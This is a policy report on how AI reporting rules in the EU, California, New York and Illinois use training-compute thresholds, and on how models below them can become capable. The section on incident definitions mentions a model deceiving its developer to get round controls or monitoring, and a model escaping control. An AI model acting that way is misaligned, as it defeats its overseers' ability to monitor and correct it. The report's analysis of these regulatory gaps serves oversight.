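# Monitoring the capabilities of AI models that fall below formal reporting thresholds

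## What do AI reporting rules cover, and what falls below them?

AI reporting rules are laws that require developers of powerful AI models to tell a government that a model exists, what dangers they have found in it, or that something has gone badly wrong. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have such rules in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four sets of rules apply only to models above a reporting threshold, and in each the first threshold is an amount of computing power used in training.

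A below-threshold model is one whose developer has no duty to report it under a particular rule. The same model can be below one rule's threshold and above another's. For example, a model trained with half the computing power set by California's threshold is still well above the EU's. Lawmakers based these thresholds on computing power because they expected the most worrying capabilities to appear first in the models that took the most computing power to train. Capabilities here means what a model can do when someone competent prompts, equips and tests it. California's legislators did not treat this expectation as certain. Their 2025 law, SB 53, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future "pose significant catastrophic risk" and require further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

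### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is a total, not a speed, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

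Lawmakers chose this number mainly because more compute has tended to mean more capability. As developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities also rise, though less predictably. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is also a practical measure for regulators because developers have to plan and pay for it in advance, so they can estimate the total before training starts. Large runs are expensive enough to keep universities and small firms out of scope without a special exemption. The same article recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since compute does not track every risk and better algorithms keep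 reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

For language models the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments that the model reads). The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working backwards through the model to correct its errors costs about twice as much again, which adds four.

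DeepSeek-V3 is a useful case to work through. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a third of the EU's main threshold of 10^25 operations and about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws. A model with the same number of active parameters would have to be trained on about 45 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold and 450 trillion to reach the US one.

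The result depends heavily on which parameter count is used for N. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU line. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with total parameters, but only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

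The guidelines allow a second method, based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Providers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. An error of that size would not move DeepSeek-V3 across any threshold, but it could easily do so for a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Both methods need inputs that a developer may never publish.

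### Which operations count towards the total

No agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Researchers' estimates often include only the last large pre-training run, the initial stage of training on a huge body of text, whereas the laws also count compute used outside that run.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes computing for the original training run and "for any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A model that a developer pre-trains with 9 × 10^25 operations and then trains with another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore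 exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

The EU total is also "cumulative", and the Commission's guidelines specify what counts toward it. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude compute spent on safety evaluations, on discarded experiments, and on training a larger "parent" model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. SB 53 has no comparable list and does not mention synthetic data, so two honest developers could calculate different California totals for similar models.

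Reporting rules may miss a model that a second company has modified. Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total exceeds the 10^25 threshold, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute and the first had no part in the extra training, so under that test neither seems to have to notify the Commission. California's wording leaves a similar gap. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, which apparently excludes a firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model with little compute.

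### The thresholds as they stand in December 2026

| Rule | Compute line | Revenue line for heavier duties | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (lighter duties from about 10^23) | None | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million a year | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million a year | From 1 January 2027 |
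| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million a year | From 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological-sequence models) | None | October 2023 to January 2025, rescinded |

The EU treats crossing its lower threshold as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is "general-purpose". The provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duty. At this level, a provider does not have to tell the Commission that its model exists. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size falls within this level.

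The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

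The EU rule is the only one of the four with a formal route to models below its compute line. A model falls under the systemic-risk duties as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, regardless of compute. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But according to the guidelines, the duty to notify the Commission currently applies only when a model crosses the compute line or when someone makes a sufficiently large modification to a model already in the systemic-risk class. A provider whose model reached top-level capabilities with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have to carry out evaluations and report incidents, but would not have to tell the Commission that the model belonged in the class.

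The figure of 10^25 dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed that figure within months. It also reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

California's law has two tiers. Any frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The second tier adds duties for *large* frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the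 previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Their release reports must summarise their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. This is the closest American laws come to requiring regular reports on unreleased models.

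The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and send its recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and that period can start once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement identifying the company, its owners and its contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements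 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul thought the original bill too broad and too vague, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's SB 53.

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits and the published risk frameworks begin in 2028, while the 72-hour incident rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no such delay. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, but the Act does not require the auditor to make new measurements of what the models can do.

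The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which set the first compute threshold that any government put into operation. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump rescinded it on taking office in January 2025. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the state threshold mirrors the order's. The state laws did not carry over the biological threshold, so a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which the order would have covered, is now far below every American threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because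 developers release the same models across the whole country.

### Four ways to fall outside a rule

A developer can lawfully report nothing for four reasons: the model used too little compute, the developer is too small, the event does not meet the definition of an incident, or the developer is outside the jurisdiction. These reasons are easy to confuse, and a legal change that addresses one may not affect the others.

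**Some models are trained with too little compute to be covered.** DeepSeek-V3 falls below the main compute threshold of every rule in the table. Under the American laws, a model's capabilities make no difference. California would not require a transparency report or an incident report for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it were as capable as any in the world. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents that involve their smaller models, but does not require it. Its whistleblower rules protect safety staff at a frontier developer who disclose catastrophic dangers from any of the company's foundation models, including those trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. These rules do not apply to a company that has never trained a frontier model.

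**Developers below the revenue threshold.** Revenue is a poor guide to what a company can afford to train, because a new laboratory may rely on investors' money for years and could pass 10^26 FLOP with almost no sales. In California, it would still have to publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but it would not have to produce a risk framework, publish risk assessments or provide summaries of internal use. The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking that fine. New York's main penalties also apply only to large developers, and the state exempts academic research at its accredited universities. The EU has no revenue threshold.

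**An event outside the definition.** Here the model and the company can both be as large as one likes. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
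- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come through weapons assistance, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Under this wording, a company would not have to report that thieves had copied a frontier model's complete weights if nobody was hurt. New York and Illinois use the same four categories. The definition also covers only events, so an unexpected ability found in a developer's own tests is not an incident. That finding reaches the state only if it appears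 in a release report or an internal-use summary.

As written, the laws can apply to **developers outside the jurisdiction**. The EU Act covers anyone who places a model on the Union market, wherever they are based, and the Commission counts uploading a model to a public download site as doing so. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house does not always avoid the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as market placement when it is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. A foreign developer can avoid the Act's duties by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company takes on the duties. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least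 partly in the state, while SB 53 has no clause on territory.

The laws are hard to enforce against some of the developers they cover. California's attorney general must bring a civil suit to impose a penalty, which is not much of a threat to a company with no staff or assets in the United States. None of the four laws reaches a developer that never offers its model in Europe or America and shares it only with its own government or military, however much compute it used.

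## How can a model below a compute threshold become highly capable?

A compute threshold separates strong models from weak ones only if a given capability takes about the same amount of training compute regardless of who trains the model or when. In practice, that amount keeps falling because developers find more efficient training methods, copy abilities from models that already have them, and add abilities through brief additional training after the main run. People who use a finished model can also get more out of it by using more computing power on each question. California and the EU count the compute used for some of these techniques but not others.

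### Better algorithms and data

Researchers express gains from better methods as *effective compute*, which is the number of operations a developer used multiplied by the efficiency of its methods relative to an older reference. If a developer's methods are four times as efficient as those of 2023, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms. California's threshold applies to the 3 × 10^25 FLOP actually used, so the developer does not have to report the run, although anyone using 2023 methods would have had to cross the threshold to get the same model.

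Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a precise definition of the multiplier. Let A be the old training method and A′ the new one. The compute-equivalent gain is the function f(C) for which

A′ with C / f(C) operations performs as well as A with C operations.

If a new training method is 10 times as efficient as the old one at a scale of 10^26 operations, it can match the old method's result with only 10^25. The efficiency gain depends on the scale of the run, so the same method can save a great deal of compute in a large run and very little in a small one.

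Most single inventions save little compute. When the same researchers swapped modern components of a small language model for older ones, one at a time, most of the modern components improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped, so the components together gave a 7.9-fold improvement over an older design, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Based on other people's work, the researchers estimate a gain of about twofold from mixture-of-experts designs and up to threefold from better data selection, though they consider the data figure highly uncertain.

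Estimates of the total yearly fall in the compute needed for equal performance vary by more than a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated a two- to sixfold fall. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts it at several-fold and possibly tenfold or more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower figures: a halving every eight months from Epoch AI (about 2.8-fold a year), a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The third figure is based on the cost of running models, which need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them, so it does not independently confirm the other two. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running models at a given benchmark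 score fell five- to tenfold a year, and reached threefold by looking only at open models and dividing out cheaper hardware.

The highest estimates come from a different method, which looks for the later model that matches an earlier score with the least compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found that the compute needed fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fitted a trend line at each capability level to the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The weighted average of the slopes was about 60-fold a year, but the weights were subjective and a few outlying models pulled the average up. In the discussion under the post, the author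 preferred the median for that reason, and pointed to three capability levels without the suspect models, where the fall was 16- to 26-fold a year.

The faster the rate, the sooner a capability can be reached with less compute than a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls to a tenth in log 10 / log r years. At threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, takes 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, after about 2.1 years.

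| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Although it is noisy, the catch-up rate is probably more relevant than the field-wide average to a government worried about models below a threshold. Such a government is concerned with when the *first* low-compute model will reach a capability, and an average is little help in predicting that. But a catch-up comparison doesn't separate the reasons a model needed little training compute. It counts a model as algorithmic progress even if the model learned from a stronger model's answers or its developer tuned it to do well on the benchmark.

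Gundlach and colleagues dispute the more basic assumption that algorithmic efficiency improves at a single rate. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after including inventions they had not tested themselves. They argue that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. They estimate by extrapolation that these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, and conclude that algorithmic progress has helped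 developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones.

This is good evidence against applying one multiplier to every developer, but weaker evidence about models near the thresholds. The test models had at most 29 million parameters, and the fitted trends start at around 10^16 FLOP, a billionth of the EU's main threshold. A developer working at 5 × 10^24 FLOP is operating at a far larger scale and already uses the transformer. The experiments cannot settle what its next efficiency gain will be, or whether a rival with ten times the compute will get more from it.

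Both laws set their thresholds in raw operations, so neither accounts for any of this. The European Commission can adjust its threshold by delegated act to reflect algorithmic improvements, but the 2023 figure is still in force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would take under 4 × 10^23 in late 2026. The EU total also excludes research experiments, so a company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP on small experiments to find a better training method, train the final model with 9 × 10^24, and remain below the threshold.

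### Distillation and reuse of existing models

In distillation, a developer has a strong model (the "teacher") produce answers or worked solutions, then trains another, usually smaller model (the "student") to reproduce them. These outputs are clear examples of the behaviour the student should acquire, which it would otherwise have to learn from much more raw text. The student therefore needs fewer training operations to reach a given level of capability.

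Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, collected measurements of distillation and three other ways around a threshold, which are fine-tuning, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model is run. In the most direct comparison they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. Other cases appear to show larger savings. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA, distilled from Meta's LLaMA2-7B, took a fiftieth of that model's compute.

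From these and similar cases, Pistillo and Villalobos take a working figure of up to about tenfold. That is generous for distillation alone, because several of their examples show only that a student was smaller or cheaper than its teacher, not that it was as good. The figure also rests on results from reinforcement-learning agents. In one experiment, agents that began by imitating trained ones caught up with an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps and finished 42 percent ahead of it. In another, reusing an earlier agent's training cut the compute needed to match that agent 10- to 15-fold, but cut the compute needed to surpass it only two- to fivefold. If language models behave the same way, copying helps developers catch up with the frontier more than it helps them pass it.

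The EU guidelines leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. They count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, unless those answers are publicly accessible. For example, training a teacher with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula. Producing text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so generating a trillion tokens of private training data with this teacher takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes another 2.7 × 10^24. The student's EU total is about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, though its abilities come partly from a model well above it.

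Two other passages in the guidelines narrow this gap. If a student starts from existing weights rather than only learning from another model's outputs, the compute that produced those weights counts toward the student's total. The guidelines also list distillation among the ways a provider develops a "model", and treat anything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as further development of the same model. On that reading, a student made by the teacher's own developer might not be a separate model, and the same duties would apply to it as to its teacher. That is hard to reconcile with excluding the teacher's compute from the count. Companies have reason to prefer the exclusion, which is the more specific of the two passages.

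SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, does not mention teacher models, and a student trained from scratch on another model's outputs does not obviously count as a modification of an existing model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, treats as open whether the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. He warns that if officials exclude it, a developer could train a large model and release only a distilled version with frontier capabilities. The developer would still be a frontier developer under the law, because it trained the teacher with more than 10^26 operations, and if its revenue is large enough, it would still have to report on risks from using the teacher internally. But it would not have to produce a release report on the student or report incidents involving only the student.

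The law is harder to apply to an unrelated company that buys access to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The company has never trained a frontier model, and even if the law counted the compute used to train the strong model, the company might not know the figure.

In a related technique, model expansion, a developer builds a trained small model into a larger one, so the larger model starts out partly trained. Pistillo and Villalobos found that this reduced training compute by between 20 and 76 percent, mostly in models far smaller than today's. When they wrote, it was unclear how the American rule would treat the compute already used to train the small model. The Commission's guidelines have since established that, in the EU, the compute used to produce any reused weights counts towards the threshold. California's phrase "other material modifications" probably has the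 same effect when a developer expands its own model.

### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Post-training is all the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Developers fine-tune the model, for instance on examples of instructions followed correctly, and then often apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This method works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers.

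These methods have required little compute for the gains they produce. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2023 survey which found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. In one case, changing the training objective greatly improved performance on practical tasks using between 0.1 and 1 percent of the original compute. For a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that is at most 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on mathematical text, improved markedly at mathematics with less than a tenth of its original compute. These results all predate the much heavier use of reinforcement learning in recent reasoning models, so 1 percent is no longer a reliable estimate of post-training compute. The capability gained per unit of compute in this newer training is less well documented.

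Post-training can change what people are able to do with a model even if it creates few new abilities. Studies of the internal workings of fine-tuned models suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or redirects abilities that the base model already had. But if nobody could get a model to write a working attack program before post-training and anybody can afterwards, that change matters for reporting, whether or not the underlying ability was already in the base model. A test of the base model can also miss abilities that a few days of further training would bring out.

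Both laws count a developer's own post-training. Unlike SB 53, the EU guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning, but they tell providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That rule seems to cover the compute used to generate the attempts a model learns from. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the auxiliary models that score those attempts. A provider whose estimate starts below the threshold must track the total throughout the model's life, so a model can enter the systemic-risk class months after release if its developer keeps training it.

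Compute counts do not measure how much a given amount of post-training achieves. Adding 5 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP raises its total under California law by 1 percent, whether the post-training improved the tone of the model's answers or taught it to find flaws in software.

### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computing power someone spends when using a model. For a fixed model, more of it generally gives better results, up to a point. The simplest method is to ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

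1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

Generating many answers and choosing the best works only if someone can tell which answer is right. A programmer can check code by running tests on it, but there is no similar test for an essay on foreign policy, so a hundred drafts of one are not much more useful than five.

A second method is to let the model reason at length before it answers, so that it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Companies train reasoning models to do this. A third method is to run the model as an agent, in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The model takes a step, reads the result and decides on the next one, perhaps for hours. Tools also make up for some of the model's weaknesses. For example, a model that is poor at arithmetic can write a short program to do the sums.

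Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising a model's inference compute 100- to 1,000-fold above the usual level for its size improves performance about as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute. Beyond that, gains level off for most tasks but continue in mathematics and coding. There, they estimate that a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. On one coding benchmark, a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute reduced the training compute needed by a factor of more than 100. These estimates come mostly from repeated sampling. They do not cover scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent, which Pistillo and Villalobos list among the techniques still to be studied.

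Taken at face value, the general estimate means that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 if its user spent a thousand times more on each question. The smaller model is at a tenth of the EU threshold, and the larger one is at the American threshold. If an ordinary answer costs a cent, the boosted one costs $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but a military laboratory or a criminal group looking for one way into a bank could easily afford it. *The Price of Progress* found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the $10 answer would cost a cent in three to four and a half years.

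Neither law counts the compute used when people run a model. The EU's total covers methods that improve a model before deployment, and California's covers training. The same operations can therefore count or not, depending on how the results are used. If a developer has a model reason at length over a million hard problems and trains a successor on the best solutions, the EU count includes all the compute that produced them, as long as the solutions stay private. None of that compute would count if customers had the model reason over the same problems and kept the answers.

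Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that reasoning at the point of use undermines regulation based on the scale of pre-training. The argument rested partly on reports that scaling was running into a shortage of data. However, the largest training runs have kept growing, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and larger runs still generally produce stronger models. Caputo also argued, independently of any slowdown, that the AI Act's duties attach to a "model", while the risk may increasingly lie in a system or agent built around one. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but whoever runs the model decides how much inference compute it gets, and with an open-weight model that can be someone unknown to the developer.

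### Fine-tuning by other companies after release

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue its training. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most are harmless adaptations, and there are too many for any regulator to read a report on each.

That is much of the reason the European Commission set its test for modifiers as high as a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will stay below this level. The guidelines make the test relative because further training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat modifiers of large models more harshly for the same work.

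Someone who modifies a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP can use up to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original compute, without becoming a provider. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at around $100 million in 2024. At that rate, the modifier could spend about $6 million on further training, while fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original compute would cost around $180,000. Stripping out safety training or adding skill in one dangerous field would probably take far less than a third. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third test today and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

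When a modifier's changes exceed the threshold, its duties depend on the original model. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier need only document its own changes and the data it used.

A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, a third of the true figure is about 1.1 × 10^24. If the developer of a similar model had published nothing, a company modifying it would become a provider after about a thirtieth as much training. The rules therefore cover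 more modifiers when developers don't publish this information, although the modifiers' calculations are also harder to check.

California has no such test. Curl writes that SB 53 seems to include the base model's compute in a fine-tuned model's total, although the law's definition of a frontier developer, which refers to the company's own compute, suggests otherwise. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If a Qwen model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used, so neither Airbnb nor the state would know whether the model had passed the threshold. Curl suggests that the state count the cumulative total but limit the frontier developer category to companies with a substantial business in developing AI.

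### Proposed repairs to the compute count

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds but change how compute is calculated. They wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines and were addressing a US executive order that has since been rescinded, but most of their proposals would also work under the laws now in force.

For fine-tuning, they would count further training only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They derive the figure from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls roughly as C^(−0.15). Random variation in the error is about 1 percent, so an improvement has to reach about 2 percent before one can be confident it is real. The compute needed for that is

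0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up. The sum is sound, but it describes more training of the general kind. Targeted post-training can change what a model does for a hundredth of that, as their own examples show, and a 15 percent rule would let it through. California's law is already stricter, since it counts every operation of a developer's own fine-tuning.

One proposal for distillation and other reuse is either to cover any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or to lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. For expanded models, the same proposal would lower the thresholds to 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24, or further if regulators wanted to be cautious. Regulators would also convert extra inference compute into its training equivalent and add that to the model's total.

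The rule about teachers is the most practical of these, at least where one company makes both models and knows both figures. Converting inference compute is much harder because the conversion rate differs between coding and other tasks, and a developer cannot know at release how much compute its users will use. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult for mathematics and coding, where hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP might become relevant. To apply any of the adjusted thresholds, a regulator must also find out which techniques were used to make a model, and a developer that stays below the ordinary threshold has no duty to disclose them.

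### Do these techniques change which models are ahead?

The largest developers can also use almost all of the methods described above. They can adopt a better optimiser, distil from their own unreleased models, and let a bigger model reason for just as long. If every developer benefits, models below a threshold may improve enormously but remain less capable than those above it, in which case the threshold will still identify the most capable models.

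This is largely right as a claim about rankings. Training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold, so effective compute at the top grows 10- to 30-fold a year. A developer with a constant budget gets only the two- to sixfold gain from efficiency. After two years, the leaders' advantage in effective compute has grown by a factor of about 25, or by more if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest runs benefit most from new algorithms.

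A model trained with less compute can still outperform one trained with more in particular cases. If a company has kept secret methods that are three times as efficient as its rivals', its run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and produces a stronger model than a rival's run of 1.2 × 10^26. California would require a report only on the rival's weaker model. A user with a hard problem and a large budget can get more from a small model than other people get from a big one at ordinary settings. Narrow fine-tuning can also put a modest model ahead in a single field, and some dangers require capability in only one field.

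But a model's rank against other models is the wrong measure for many of the harms that reporting rules are meant to catch. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen does not become safe because newer models can do it better. Stronger models may help defenders, which could offset some of the danger in computer security, though much less obviously in biology. California defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, with fixed figures for casualties and damage. The EU's test of high-impact capabilities is relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission says the bar will move as those models improve. A capability that would have put a model in the systemic-risk class in 2024 may no longer do so in 2027, when many more people can train a model that has it.

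If large models usually reach a capability first, a government that tests them carefully gets a warning before models below the threshold reach it. For a tenfold drop in compute, that warning is about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and seven to ten months at the highest estimates of the rate. The warning depends on testers looking for that particular capability in the large model, putting enough effort into bringing it out, and passing the result to people who can act on it. There may be no warning for a model specialised in one field, because a larger general model may not have shown the ability first.

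## Have models below the thresholds reached capabilities that governments did not expect?

Developers have trained highly capable models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, and some with less than the EU's 10^25. New models have also surprised governments, but there is much less public evidence that a model below the thresholds has done so through its capabilities. Anthropic's Mythos, which alarmed Washington in spring 2026, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. DeepSeek's R1 took far less than either threshold, but it surprised governments mainly by its low cost and Chinese origin, since an American model could already do much the same things.

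### What officials expected in 2023 and 2024

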